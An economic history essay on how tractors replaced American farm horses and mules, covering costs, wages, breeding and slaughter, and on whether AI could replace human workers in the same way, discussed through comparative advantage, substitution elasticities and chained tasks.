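Suppose the mule spent all 800 hours of its working year on corn. An acre of corn took mules about 25 hours and a tractor 4.7 hours, and using the tractor also cut human labour by 18 hours. The mule's year would therefore cover about 32 acres, which a tractor could work in 152 hours. The account below is calculated from James and Barlow's figures.

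| Cost of the same year's work, 1943 | One mule | Tractor |
|---|---|---|
| Feed | $144 | – |
| Depreciation and interest on the mule | $26 | – |
| Tending, harness, vet and shoeing | $28 | – |
| Less value of manure | –$12 | – |
| Tractor, 152 hours at 54 cents | – | $82 |
| Implements | $18 | $27 |
| Extra field labour needed with a mule | $78 | – |
| **Total** | **$282** | **$109** |

The mule cost $173 a year more than the tractor time that could replace it. Feed was expensive in 1943, as James and Barlow warned, but the mule would still have cost $101 more with feed at half the price and $29 more with free feed. The costs would have been roughly equal only if both the feed and the mule were free.

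The same figures give a value for Clark's wage. A tractor could do the work for $109, while using a mule required $18 for implements and $78 for extra labour. The farmer would therefore have paid at most $13 for the mule's whole year of work, or less than two cents an hour. Feed was only part of the problem, because the cost of the driver's additional time left the farmer almost nothing to pay for the mule.

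This calculation assumes a farm large enough to keep a tractor busy for 92 days a year, the average for the medium-sized tractors in the survey. Many farms were much smaller. A medium tractor cost $1,015, and the average farm with one tractor had another $826 invested in implements for it, not counting combines and peanut pickers. A mule cost $246. Depreciation and interest on the tractor and implements came to about $224 a year, however little the farmer used them. Each mule's worth of work cost about $71 more in fuel, repairs and other running costs.

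A tractor therefore paid for itself only on farms with enough work for it. The next table gives the break-even point as the number of mules the tractor would have to replace. It shows the results with feed at its 1943 price and at half that price, and with labour valued either at the 1943 wage or at nothing, as for a family with no other use for its time.

| Work needed before a tractor was cheaper | Labour at the 1943 wage | Labour worth nothing |
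|---|---|---|
| Feed at the 1943 price | 1.1 mules | 1.9 mules |
| Feed at half price | 1.6 mules | 5.1 mules |

At 1943 prices, a tractor was cheaper than mules once a farm had work for slightly more than one mule, or about 35 acres of corn. Cheap feed or cheap labour alone would not have raised that threshold much, but together they raised it to five mules, or about 165 acres. This explains much of why mules lasted longest in the cotton South, where farms were small and landowners needed to keep workers through the year for the picking.

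Real farms did not match the table exactly, partly because farmers kept spare animals for the busy seasons. The savings also varied by crop. A tractor cut the operating cost of an acre by 47 per cent for soybeans but only 18 per cent for cotton, which workers still hoed and picked by hand. Picking took 82.5 of the 134.5 hours of labour on an acre of cotton grown with mules, and a tractor saved none of that time. Farmers also still used animals for some jobs. Of the 61 mechanised farms, 58 still kept horses or mules, and the average across all the farms was 13 animals.

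### Wages and better tractors

Manuelli and Seshadri (2013) report in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* that, as tractors spread, real wages on American farms were flat from 1910 until about 1930, halved between 1930 and 1934, and doubled between 1940 and 1950.

The first wave of tractors reached farms before 1930, while farm wages were flat, so wages cannot explain it. Falling tractor prices and the cost of feed during the First World War are better explanations. In the Illinois accounts, feed rose from 67.5 per cent of the cost of a horse in 1913 to 78.8 per cent in 1917, the year the Fordson went on sale.

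In the early 1930s, almost every price moved in favour of horses. Labour and crops, including feed, suddenly became cheap. Tractor makers, by then few in number, barely changed their prices between 1929 and 1933, so tractors became more expensive compared with everything else and farmers bought fewer of them.

Rising wages in the 1940s had the opposite effect, and coincided with the fastest spread of tractors and the steepest decline in horses. Olmstead and Rhode give a reason to expect farms that depended on family labour to respond strongly. A farm had to feed its family members whether or not they worked, so their time cost little extra. Once there was more work than they could do, the farm had to hire somebody, and the cost of an additional hour of labour jumped. Larger farms reached that point first, which fits the fact that they bought tractors earlier.

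Tractor sellers were promoting labour savings well before wages rose. Bush's *horsepower vs tractor power* reprints a 1930 advertisement in which a Farmall dealer in Daviess County, Missouri, claimed that one tractor and its equipment replaced eight horses and two men for less than $3 a day. The dealer also offered to take unwanted horses in exchange. The advertised cost was unrealistically low. Small general-purpose tractors in South Dakota cost their owners about $8 a day that year, including $3.61 for fuel and oil, so the dealer can hardly have counted much beyond fuel and oil.

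Tractors were also becoming better value. The medium-sized tractors in the North Carolina survey cost $5.36 a day in 1943, about a third less than the small ones in South Dakota in 1930, although they were more powerful. They also worked more days a year, 92 against 62, and their owners expected them to last ten years instead of eight. The two studies calculated costs differently (South Dakota charged 8 per cent interest and North Carolina 5), but that explains only a small part of the difference in daily cost.

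### How much was due to wages, and how much to horse prices?

Manuelli and Seshadri built a model of American farming from 1910 to 1960 to measure these influences. Its farmers hire the most profitable mix of land, labour, horses and tractors at the going prices. They have no trouble getting credit or learning to use a tractor, and no attachment to their animals. If this model can reproduce the slow spread of tractors, then prices and quality are enough to explain it.

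The yearly cost of a horse in the model is the value it loses over the year, plus interest and upkeep. This equals p − (1 − d)p′/(1 + r) + c, where p is the price of a horse now, p′ the price next year, d the rate at which horses wear out, r the interest rate and c the cost of feed and care. For the $246 North Carolina mule, losing 8.1 per cent of its value a year with interest at 5 per cent, lost value and interest come to about $31 if prices are steady and about $52 if mule prices are falling by 10 per cent a year. Falling prices therefore raise the yearly cost of owning an animal, even though a low price reduces it.

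The model also needs elasticities of substitution, which measure how easily one input can replace another. Manuelli and Seshadri estimated an elasticity of about 5.5 between tractor work and horse work, so the two were close substitutes. If horse work became 10 per cent more expensive relative to tractor work, farmers would cut their use of horse work relative to tractor work by about 40 per cent. The estimates were 1.7 between tractors and labour but only 1.1 between horses and labour. Farmers could therefore replace labour more easily with tractors than with horses, so higher wages favoured tractors.

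With actual prices, wages and interest rates as inputs, the model closely matched the real spread of tractors. Manuelli and Seshadri then held one factor at a time at its 1910 level. With wages fixed, the model predicted about 30 per cent fewer tractors in the late 1950s. With tractor quality fixed, it predicted far too few in every decade, especially after 1940. Fixing horse prices had "hardly any effect", because the price of the animal was a small part of the cost of using it.

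They conclude that rising wages mattered more for the timing than better tractors. Their experiments seem to support the reverse, since freezing tractor quality hurt the predictions more than freezing wages did. The 30 per cent shortfall with wages frozen also means that most of the tractors would have arrived anyway. On this evidence, higher wages sped up the replacement of horses, but horses would have lost most of their work even if wages had not risen.

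Olmstead and Rhode studied the same question by statistically comparing the 48 states at eight farm censuses between 1920 and 1959. Large farms bought more tractors, but farmers with tractors also bought more land, so Olmstead and Rhode estimated the two effects together. They measured adoption by the odds that a farm had a tractor, which are one to four if 20 per cent of farms have one. A 10 per cent increase in cropland per farm raised the odds by about 8 per cent, enough to raise the share of farms with tractors from 20 to about 21 per cent. In the other direction, a 10 per cent rise in the odds increased cropland per farm by about 2.4 per cent.

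The odds that a farm had a tractor rose roughly seventy-fold between 1920 and 1960. Olmstead and Rhode attribute about 8 per cent of that growth, measured in logarithms, to larger farms and another 22 per cent to the fall in tractor and fuel costs relative to farm wages. The 22 per cent is a rough figure, because neither the tractor-cost effect nor the fuel-cost effect is clearly different from zero by itself. Most of the rest falls under time effects, which are changes that happened everywhere at once, such as better tractors and the spread of information about them.

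The two studies agree more than they seem to. Both find that farm wages played a real but limited part, and both attribute much of the change to improvements in the tractor. Manuelli and Seshadri measure those improvements directly, while Olmstead and Rhode mostly leave them in the time effects. The studies disagree about whether falling horse prices delayed the change. Olmstead and Rhode's regression cannot settle this, because horse prices moved together across the country, so the time effects absorb them too. Their case rests on when prices fell and on evidence from the South.

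The mule cost $198 a year to keep. Depreciation and interest on the animal made up $26 of that, or 13 per cent, so halving the price of mules would have saved about $13 a year. Manuelli and Seshadri are right that this effect was small. But feed was 73 per cent of the cost, and halving its price would have saved $72. Olmstead and Rhode's argument covers feed as well as horses, while the experiment that Manuelli and Seshadri report did not change feed prices. Low prices probably did delay the switch to tractors, then, but mainly because corn and hay were cheap. Cheap animals mattered most to farmers short of cash, who could find $246 for a mule more easily than $1,015 for a tractor.

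After 1940, the model predicted a steeper fall in the number of horses than actually took place, so many farmers kept animals for longer than prices alone would justify. Csorba's survey for 1956 found that some of these animals did little work. About a third of American farms used horses or mules for at least one day that year, and two-thirds of those farms used them for fewer than ten days.

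## Who decided that there would be fewer horses, and how fast did it happen?

The owners of about nine million mares decided how many horses there would be. Each spring they chose whether to pay for a foal that would not be ready for full work for about four years. No government or company planned the decline. In the early 1920s, farmers stopped breeding enough mares to replace the horses that grew old and died. Slaughter had little to do with the decline until after the Second World War. The idle horses that farmers still kept in 1956 were what remained of this shrinking herd.

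### Breeding as a business

Breeding was a paid service long before tractors arrived. According to census figures in USDA's *Horses, Mules, and Motor Vehicles* (1925), American farms in January 1920 had 9.0 million mares and 8.1 million geldings (castrated males, which are much easier to handle than stallions) aged two and over, but only 129,361 stallions. According to Olmstead and Rhode, 73 per cent of farms had horses and 1.5 per cent had a stallion. Other farmers paid a stallion's owner to breed their mares, or the owner of a jack (a male donkey) if they wanted a mule. Stallions sold for about five times as much as geldings.

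After 1900 about half the states, including nearly all of the Midwest, passed laws to license the animals that owners offered for public breeding. Many also set up inspections and standard contracts. The licences show when people left the business.

Missouri and the states around it were the centre of the trade. They had cheap feed and skilled breeders, and they shipped horses and mules all over the country. By 1910 farmers on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts were raising too few foals to replace their own animals. Prices were higher farther from Missouri, but they rose and fell together everywhere, so a fall in demand in a distant city soon lowered the price a Missouri breeder could get.

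Owners could easily have bred many more animals. In January 1920, farms had about 1.6 million horse and mule foals under a year old, fewer than one for every five mares. Owners could also reduce breeding quickly, as they did when horse prices fell in the mid-1890s, a time when few people had seen a tractor.

Many farmers raised foals as a sideline. Frame (1927), in *The Horse and Mule Outlook*, a University of Missouri circular, explained that where a mare had little work to do around foaling time, raising a colt to weaning cost little more than the breeding fee. After that the colt needed cheap pasture and rough feed, and at three it could do enough light farm work to cover the cost of its keep. Farmers in that position could keep breeding horses at prices that made others stop.

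### Dobbin's q

Olmstead and Rhode summarise a breeder's choice as the price of a grown horse divided by the cost of raising one. They call this ratio "Dobbin's q", after Tobin's q, which compares the market price of an asset with the cost of making a new one. Raising a foal is profitable when the ratio is above one, but when it is below one, a farmer who needs a horse does better to buy a grown one.

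Suppose it costs $100 to raise a colt. Frame gives the average price that American farmers received for a horse as $146 in 1910, so q, the price divided by the cost, would be 1.46 and the breeder would make $46. In 1924 the average price was $76. At the same cost, q would be 0.76 and the breeder would lose $24 on every colt. Cheaper feed would reduce the loss, but the cost of raising a colt would have to fall by almost a quarter for the breeder to break even. The breeder also has to guess what the price will be four years later.

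To test whether breeders behaved this way, Olmstead and Rhode started from a 1912 government survey of what it cost to raise a horse to the age of three. They used the prices of feed, labour, land and credit to make two estimates of how that cost changed over time. Then they compared yearly changes in q with yearly changes in colts as a share of all horses and mules, from 1914 to 1960. A lasting 10 per cent fall in q reduced the share of colts by 6.8 to 9.2 per cent. About a third of the response came in the same year, and the rest over the next three years.

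This is strong evidence that breeders followed prices. It is much weaker evidence for Olmstead and Rhode's interpretation, that breeders cut back because they foresaw tractors replacing horses. A breeder could respond to q without having any opinion about tractors, and low prices had also driven breeders out of the business in the 1890s.

In the 1920s, people who knew the horse trade well could still see the decline as an ordinary slump. Frame described a cycle of about 22 years in what a horse's price would buy, going back to 1867. When horses were expensive, farmers bred too many and took a year or two to notice. Several years' worth of colts were still growing up by then, so the number of working horses kept rising after breeding had slowed. Frame accepted that cars, trucks and tractors had permanently replaced many horses, but he expected the cycle to resume at a lower level and thought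 that colts bred cheaply in 1927 would probably sell at a profit. Prices and breeding did recover a little in the mid-1930s, but they fell again after the late 1930s, and the working horse did not come back.

### The breeders leave

The number of foals fell long before most farms had a tractor. Frame reports 87.7 colts for every thousand horses and mules in 1910, 63.0 in 1920 and 33.8 in 1926. Keeping the herd at a constant size required roughly 70. The Horse and Mule Association of America had a similar rule that about 15 per cent of the animals had to be under two years old, according to a 1936 Southern Planter editorial (reprinted on a North Carolina history blog as *Editorial Warns of Coming Shortage of Horses and Mules, 1936*, 2013). In 1925, 7 per cent of American horses were that young.

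Stallion owners were leaving too. In six important breeding states, the number of licensed stallions and jacks peaked around 1915, and Olmstead and Rhode found that within a decade it had typically fallen by more than two-thirds. The fees were tiny in most states, so owners who stopped paying them had probably given up the business. In 22 states that USDA could compare, registrations of purebred stallions fell by 11 per cent between 1921 and 1922 alone. (Registrations of other stallions fell further, but some states had begun to ban them.)

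Frame also shows where farmers had stopped replacing their animals. At the 1925 breeding rate, replacing every horse in the country would have taken 27.7 years. It would have taken 65 years in a group of states that included New York and Pennsylvania, and 142 years in a group that included most of New England, both far longer than most horses live. Low breeding rates were less alarming there than in the Midwest, because northeastern farmers had long bought their horses from the Midwest. Missouri and Illinois were in a group that needed 34 years, so the region that supplied the others was no longer replacing its own horses.

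Mules lasted longer than horses because farmers in the cotton South still wanted them. The number of mules on farms rose from 4.2 million in 1910 to 5.8 million in 1926, while the number of horses fell from 19.8 million to 15.8 million.

By the mid-1920s the Department of Agriculture was publishing articles with titles such as "Shortage of Work Animals in Sight". In its 1931 yearbook, the department calculated that the country needed a million horse foals and 300,000 mule foals a year to maintain the number of work animals, and was producing about half of that. The department assumed that farmers would still want that many animals in the future.

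### What half the foals did to the herd

The 1931 figures show how a drop in births gradually shrinks a herd. *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population* (Kilby 2007) reprints a series that puts the number of horses and mules at 18.9 million in 1930. If 1.3 million foals a year would have kept that number steady, about 1.3 million animals, or 7 per cent, were dying each year. With only 650,000 foals, the herd shrank by 650,000, or 3.4 per cent. A farmer with ten horses would hardly notice that loss in one year. The table shows what happens if the decline continues at the same rate.

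| Horses and mules (millions) | Births at half the replacement rate | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 18.9 | 18.9 |
| 1935 | 15.9 | 16.7 |
| 1940 | 13.3 | 13.9 |
| 1945 | 11.2 | 11.6 |
| 1950 | 9.4 | 7.6 |

This simple calculation stays within about 5 per cent of the real numbers for fifteen years, and it can explain the decline up to 1945 without a rise in the death rate. After that the herd shrank faster than the calculation predicts, partly because breeding had dropped again.

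The calculation also leaves out age. Old horses are more likely to die than young ones, and the herd was getting older. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that the average age of horses and mules on farms rose from about nine years in 1923 to more than twelve and a half in 1935. Frame had predicted in 1927 that this aging would make the herd shrink by a larger percentage each year, even if breeding did not decline further.

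The number of working animals also lagged behind births at the start of the decline. It peaked in 1923, five years after the total number of animals, because foals born in years with more births were still reaching working age. Counting teams in the fields that year would have given no sign of the coming decline, even though breeders had been cutting back for years.

The power that farmers added each year is a better guide to their choices than the power they already had. From the mid-1920s, horses made up only 15 to 30 per cent of new farm power, except at the bottom of the Depression in 1932 and 1933. In 1930, animals still supplied 60 per cent of all the pulling power on farms. Olmstead and Rhode measured new tractors by their belt power, which is greater than their pulling power, so horses' share of new pulling power was somewhat larger than 15 to 30 per cent, but still smaller than their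 share of existing pulling power.

### How the horses died

Most of the animals that tractors replaced seem to have died on farms. Csorba compares the number slaughtered in federally inspected plants with the yearly decline in the number on farms. In 1940, the plants slaughtered about 19,000 animals, equal to 6 per cent of the decline. Slaughter averaged about 40 per cent of the decline from 1948 to 1958 and reached 49 per cent in 1956. Most of the meat became dog and cat food.

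These percentages overstate how many horses were slaughtered. Csorba counts the animals "disappearing" from farms as the difference between one January and the next, so each foal born during the year offsets a death. If seven in a hundred animals died each year, about a million died in 1940, and the 19,000 that Csorba's table lists as slaughtered at inspected plants were about 2 per cent of them. Horses could also be killed elsewhere, which would raise the share slaughtered, though probably not enough to change the conclusion for 1940. From 1940 to 1958 the inspected plants took about 3.4 million animals, while the number on farms fell by 11.4 million.

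Olmstead and Rhode think that tractors would have replaced animals faster if more farmers had sold their old horses for meat. Farmers kept them partly out of affection and partly for financial reasons. A farmer had already paid to raise a ten-year-old horse, so it was worth keeping as long as its odd jobs covered the cost of its feed, even when raising another would not have been worthwhile.

### Was it sudden?

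*Horses*, a five-minute talk posted online in December 2025 by Andy Jones, one of the first researchers at the AI company Anthropic, describes a much faster decline. Jones says that engines improved steadily, by about 20 per cent a decade for two centuries, but matched horses suddenly, and that 90 per cent of American horses then disappeared between 1930 and 1950.

In those twenty years, the number of horses and mules fell by 60 per cent in Kilby's series, not 90 per cent, and the pulling power of farm animals fell by 53 per cent in Olmstead and Rhode's. The talk's chart shows horses per person, as readers on Hacker News, a technology forum, noticed. That measure falls when the population grows, even if the number of horses stays the same, and the American population grew by about 70 per cent between 1920 and 1960. The next table gives the fall on each measure, using census population figures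 for the second row.

| Fall in | 1930–1950 | 1930–1960 | 1920–1960 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horses and mules | 60% | 84% | 88% |
| Horses and mules per person | 67% | 89% | 93% |
| Pulling power of farm animals | 53% | 82% | 86% |

No row reaches a 90 per cent fall by 1950, though horses per person comes very close by 1960. Jones also says that 93 per cent of the 25 million horses of 1920 had gone "not very long after", and horses per person fell by exactly that much over the next forty years. The talk's percentages are therefore about right for horses per person, but the decline took thirty or forty years rather than twenty.

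Jones's claim that the change was sudden is better supported than the dates. The talk's other example is chess, where computers improved steadily for decades. A grandmaster could expect to win 90 per cent of games against a computer in 2000 and to lose 90 per cent ten years later. A small lead in strength produces a large lead in results, so steady progress can cause an abrupt change. Similarly, horses' share of new investment in farm power fell from nearly all to less than a third in about fifteen years. But that change was over by the mid-1920s, before Jones's twenty-year period.

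Even then, engines drew level with horses one job at a time, whereas in chess there was one contest to win.

The talk ends with Jones's own job. In 2024 he and other long-serving staff answered about 4,000 questions a month from new employees. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, began answering some of them in December. Six months later, Jones was getting 80 per cent fewer questions, and Claude was answering 30,000 a month. Jones hopes that people will get "the two decades that horses did" but expects them to get much less time.

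The extra questions went to the machine, as the extra loads had gone to trucks. This change was faster than the horse's decline because nobody had to wait for an older way of answering questions to wear out, whereas a farmer with a sound six-year-old team had a reason to use it for another ten years. Jones kept the job, since answering questions was only part of it. The task disappeared in six months, and the fall in horse numbers is a poor guide to how fast that can happen.

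### Why people are different

A Hacker News reader objected that in this comparison horses stand for jobs, not for people. The history of breeding supports the objection. Low prices could reduce the number of horses only because breeders controlled whether the animals bred, paid to raise the foals, and then owned the grown horses. Parents decide whether to have children and pay to raise them, but grown children keep their own wages. Parents who expected wages to halve by 2050 might worry, and some might have fewer children, but they would not be losing money on an investment, as a Missouri breeder was in 1924.

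Human births may not even move in the direction that Dobbin's q would predict. Another reader pointed out that population forecasts expect prosperity to reduce births, while breeders raise more foals when the price of horses goes up.

Human reproduction has sometimes been closer to horse breeding. On farms where children worked from an early age and later supported their parents, a child was partly an investment. Under slavery, an owner could sell a child or take the proceeds of the child's work for life, and so could calculate the return on a birth as a horse breeder did. Both depended on one person having a claim on another's future work. Where the law gives nobody such a claim, a fall in the value of work does not by itself give anyone a reason to have fewer children.

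The human population also turns over much more slowly. Every year, 7 per cent of horses needed replacing, whereas one commenter on the forum estimated that the human population would fall by about 1.2 per cent a year if all births stopped. Nearly everyone who will look for work in the next fifteen years is already alive, so a fall in births now would barely change the number of job seekers over that period.

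Training for an occupation is the human decision that most resembles breeding a mare. Suppose training as a translator costs $80,000 in fees and lost wages and raises pay by $6,000 a year for thirty years. Ignoring interest, the training returns $180,000, or 2.25 times its cost. If software cuts the extra pay to $2,000 a year, the training returns $60,000, or 0.75 times its cost, and a school leaver would do better to choose something else. But a translator of 45 has already paid for the training and will stay as long as the work pays better than the alternatives.

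The occupation would then shrink because fewer young people joined it, and its average age would rise, as the herd's did. If careers last forty years and workers are spread evenly across them, an occupation that takes in half its usual number of recruits loses an eighth of its workers in ten years and a quarter in twenty. An early sign of decline would be a drop in the hiring of young workers while total employment still looked healthy. Employment could fall faster than the number of horses did, because employers can also dismiss people they have already trained.

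Reduced recruitment differs from reduced horse breeding because people who don't enter an occupation still have to earn a living. As fewer foals were born, fewer horses competed for the remaining work, which helped support the price of those still alive. When an occupation such as translation stops recruiting, school leavers who might have entered it look for work in other occupations. Pay there will come under pressure unless those occupations are growing or include work that machines cannot take.

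## Can AI replace people as fully as engines replaced horses?

Economists who reject the comparison between people and horses often begin by noting that people can do a wider range of work. A school leaver who gives up on translation can train as a nurse or an electrician, while a city horse that lost its cart to a truck in 1922 could only pull something else, and tractors were already taking over that work too. Some economists add a more general argument that a worker who is worse than a machine at everything will still be less bad at some tasks than at others, and so will always have something useful to do. That argument would apply to horses as well, so we can test it against their history.

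### A job for the horse, but not its keep

The general argument relies on comparative advantage. A producer has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less other output to do that task than a rival does. Suppose a horse can plough 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles a day (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile), while a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The tractor is better at both jobs, but it gives up 10 ton-miles for every acre it ploughs, while the horse gives up only 5. The horse therefore has the comparative advantage in ploughing.

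Suppose a farmer has one tractor and one horse, three acres to plough a day, and customers for any hauling the farm can offer. If the tractor ploughs all three acres, it has two-fifths of the day left and hauls 20 ton-miles. If the horse ploughs one acre and the tractor ploughs the other two, the tractor has three-fifths of the day left and hauls 30 ton-miles. By ploughing that acre, the horse adds 10 ton-miles of hauling, twice what it could have hauled itself.

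In *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (2015), the economists Joel Mokyr, Chris Vickers and Nicolas Ziebarth called it "nonsensical" to suppose that robots could have a comparative advantage in every activity, and concluded that most workers would still have useful tasks in a much more automated economy. They are right about the arithmetic. If a machine is ten times better than a horse at hauling and five times better at ploughing, the horse still has a comparative advantage in ploughing.

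But a farmer keeps a horse only if its work covers its upkeep, say 50 cents a day. Suppose a day of tractor work costs $5 and anyone can buy another tractor. Competition between hauliers pushes the price of hauling down to 10 cents a ton-mile, so the horse's extra 10 ton-miles are worth $1. The table repeats this calculation as tractors get cheaper.

| Cost of a tractor day | Price of a ton-mile | Value the horse adds in a day | Left after upkeep |
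|---|---|---|---|
| $5.00 | 10 cents | $1.00 | 50 cents |
| $2.50 | 5 cents | 50 cents | nothing |
| $2.00 | 4 cents | 40 cents | –10 cents |
| $1.00 | 2 cents | 20 cents | –30 cents |

The horse keeps its comparative advantage in every row and always has useful work to do. Its day is always worth a fifth of a tractor day, because the tractor ploughs five times as much. Once a fifth of a tractor day costs less than 50 cents, the farmer should sell the horse and buy a little more tractor time. An owner can use comparative advantage to divide work among the animals and machines already on the farm, but not to decide whether an animal is worth keeping.

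Most of the damage in this example comes from the assumption that anyone can buy another tractor. If the county had one tractor and could get no more, the tractor's time would be very valuable, and a horse that freed some of it would earn many times the cost of its feed. The same holds for AI. It takes about twenty years to raise and educate a worker, but a company can start another copy of a model in minutes if it has the chips to run it. While chips are scarce, their owners will use them where they earn most and leave other work to people, but as computing gets cheaper, people move down the table.

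The same arithmetic applies to people. Suppose AI can do everything a person can, and needs $3 of computing to match an hour of the person's work at the task where the person compares best. No employer will pay much more than $3 for that hour, so somebody who needs $40 a day to live would have to work more than 13 hours a day. People would be better off if AI also made food and housing much cheaper. Horse feed got cheaper as tractors spread, but demand from cattle and hogs limited the fall in price. People might likewise have to bid against other users for land and energy.

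### How easily one replaces the other

Comparative advantage determines who does which job, but the amount of human work that buyers still want depends on how readily they switch to machine work when it gets cheaper. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage change in the ratio of the two inputs that buyers use, divided by the percentage change in their relative price. The table shows what happens at four values of this elasticity when the price of machine work halves and wages stay the same.

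| Elasticity | Machine work used per hour of human work | Spending on machine work per dollar of wages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as much | 0.7 times as much |
| 1 | 2 times | unchanged |
| 2 | 4 times | 2 times |
| 5.5 | 45 times | 23 times |

Cheaper machines raise the share of spending that goes to people if the elasticity of substitution is below one, because neither input can easily replace the other, and lower that share if the elasticity is above one. The last row uses the elasticity that Manuelli and Seshadri estimated between tractor work and horse work. Perfect substitutes have an infinite elasticity, so buyers choose only the cheaper one, however small the price difference.

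Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, an essay for the blog Maximum Progress, argues that engines were nearly perfect substitutes for horses but that AI systems are far from perfect substitutes for people. A perfect substitute would replace people at the same rate in every job, so an AI system that could do the work of ten software engineers could also do the work of ten mechanics or ten piano teachers. Real AI is far more uneven. Computers can easily multiply ten-digit numbers but have difficulty moving around a room, which any toddler can do. Even people with and without college degrees are imperfect substitutes for each other, with an elasticity of substitution just under 2.

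This argument's account of horses is poor history. Tabarrok writes that engines were "pretty much just 100x better than horses at all of their tasks", but they were much better at some tasks than others. The Fordson suited grain far better than row crops, and even in the 1940s a tractor saved much more on soybeans than on cotton. An elasticity of 5.5 is high but far from infinite. Unlike any engine, horses also bred their own replacements, recovered from small injuries without a mechanic and could live on grass. Farmers valued these abilities and still gave up their horses, so the unevenness of a machine's abilities is, alone, weak protection from being replaced by it.

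The half about people is stronger, as a formula shows. If the elasticity of substitution between AI and human work is 2, output can be (√A + √H)², where A is the amount of AI work and H the amount of human work. With one unit of each, output is 4, and a little more human work adds 2 per unit. If A rises to 100, output is 121, and a little more human work adds 11 per unit, five and a half times as much. This happens even though people's share of output falls from a half to an eleventh. If AI were a perfect substitute, output would be A + H, and human work would add 1 per unit however much AI there was.

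Tabarrok also concludes that more AI always raises the physical product of human labour when the two are imperfect substitutes. But he warns that AI might make the goods people can produce so abundant that their prices fall faster than productivity rises. Scarce land or factory sites could also hold wages down.

A more basic problem is that the formula makes people harder to replace as the amount of AI grows. With 100 units of AI for every unit of human work, a person's hour is worth 10 hours of AI. With 10,000 units, it is worth 100 hours, and the number rises without limit. That makes sense if some necessary work is beyond AI at any price. But suppose AI can do every job, and at its worst job needs 20 hours to match one human hour. Then nobody will pay more for the human hour than 20 hours of AI would cost, and the tractor arithmetic applies again. So whether AI is completely unable to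 do some work matters more than the undisputed fact that it does some jobs better than others.

### Who gets to use the tools

Tabarrok's other production-side argument is that people can use technology, while horses "can't drive a tractor". Farmers still earn a good living although food has become very cheap, because machinery lets each of them grow much more. As AI spreads, investment in equipment should raise human productivity in the same way.

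Equipment did make horses more productive, though. A horse could move far more by pulling a canal boat or a streetcar on rails than by pulling a load on an ordinary road. But equipment helped horses only until something better could pull it. The Fordson tractor pulled the ploughs and harrows that farmers had bought for their horses.

Tractors needed human drivers, but AI can operate many of the tools of office work itself. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for a model released in 2026, reports that the model scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer software, at about 40 minutes a task. An earlier OpenAI model scored 65.7 per cent and took about 75 minutes. Employers can therefore choose whether a person or an AI system uses the software they buy. Better tools will still raise some people's pay, but the ability to use tools, which set people apart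 from horses, does not set them apart from AI.

Tabarrok also expects people to move up a level as AI takes over the work below them, so that once AI can do what graduate students do, everyone can run a research laboratory or a company staffed by AI. This requires AI to remain worse at directing work than at doing it, and it requires enough laboratories and companies worth running. Few of the hired hands whom tractors replaced went on to manage farms.

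### Moving into new tasks

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo explain why two centuries of machinery did not leave people without work. In their models, automation takes tasks away from workers while the economy creates new tasks where people have the comparative advantage. Demand for labour depends on which process is faster. Farm workers' grandchildren, for example, became machinists and clerks, and later generations became programmers.

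Horses also gained new tasks for a while. Railway stations created work pulling cabs, and three-ton steam pumps needed teams to pull them. But horses got these jobs only because they were the best pullers available at the time. New kinds of haulage kept appearing after 1920, and trucks did that work from the start.

AI could replace people as fully as engines replaced horses if people lose their advantage in the newest tasks, which Acemoglu and Restrepo assume in their models. The assumption was sensible for earlier machines, because an engineer could not design a machine for a job before the job existed, and the design then took years, during which only people could do the work. But a general AI system can attempt a new task on the day somebody describes it.

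People still seem to learn unfamiliar work better than AI models do. The research group Epoch AI had models play a complicated board game, Earthborne Rangers, repeatedly to see whether they would improve. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that by July the group had found little evidence of learning from experience. A person who starts a new job badly but becomes good at it within months has an advantage over such models. The advantage may not last long in any particular job, because once a developer has trained a model to do it, every copy has the skill, whereas each new employee has to learn it from the beginning.

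Some new work is appearing around AI itself. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found clients combining skills in new ways and giving AI-related projects larger budgets and more hours. OpenAI has an obvious interest in that finding, and growth in AI-related projects is little evidence of what has happened to freelancers whose clients have stopped posting jobs. Still, Acemoglu and Restrepo's account would predict this kind of growth.

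### When the steps of a job are linked

All of these arguments assume that an employer can assign each task separately. But in most jobs one step feeds the next, and *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can keep a step from going to whoever has the comparative advantage in it, even when people are clearly better at it than AI.

In their model, a person can do a step by hand or let AI attempt it and check the result, repeating until the AI succeeds. If each check takes t minutes and the AI succeeds with probability q, the person can expect to spend t/q minutes checking. They say a person has the comparative advantage at a step when doing it by hand takes less time than that. Their main example has three steps in a row, and the table assumes their time units are minutes.

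| Step | By hand | Checking one AI attempt | Chance AI succeeds | Expected time if AI does this step alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If the firm assigns each step separately, it should give the first two to the person and the last to AI, for a total of 35.4 minutes. But it can also let AI run all three steps and have the person spend 4 minutes checking only the final result. The whole run succeeds about 26 per cent of the time (0.95 × 0.30 × 0.90), so the person checks about 3.9 runs on average before one succeeds, which takes 15.6 minutes.

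AI ends up doing step 2, even though it fails there seven times in ten and a person would need only about half as much time. Giving that step to the person would break the run of AI steps and bring back the 25 minutes at step 1. Demirer and colleagues prove that this can happen however large the person's advantage at the middle step, as long as the steps on either side suit AI well enough. The North Carolina mules of 1943 had a similar problem, because working with them took extra human labour however cheap the animals were. Putting a person in the middle of an automated process adds handovers and checking, which lower wages don't remove.

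The order of the steps also affects how many of them AI will do. Demirer and colleagues give an example with two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. When the two kinds alternate, the fastest arrangement uses no AI and takes 28 minutes. When the two steps that AI does fairly well are adjacent, AI does both in one run and the total drops to about 24 minutes. The number of tasks that AI can do in an occupation is therefore a poor guide to how many it will do.

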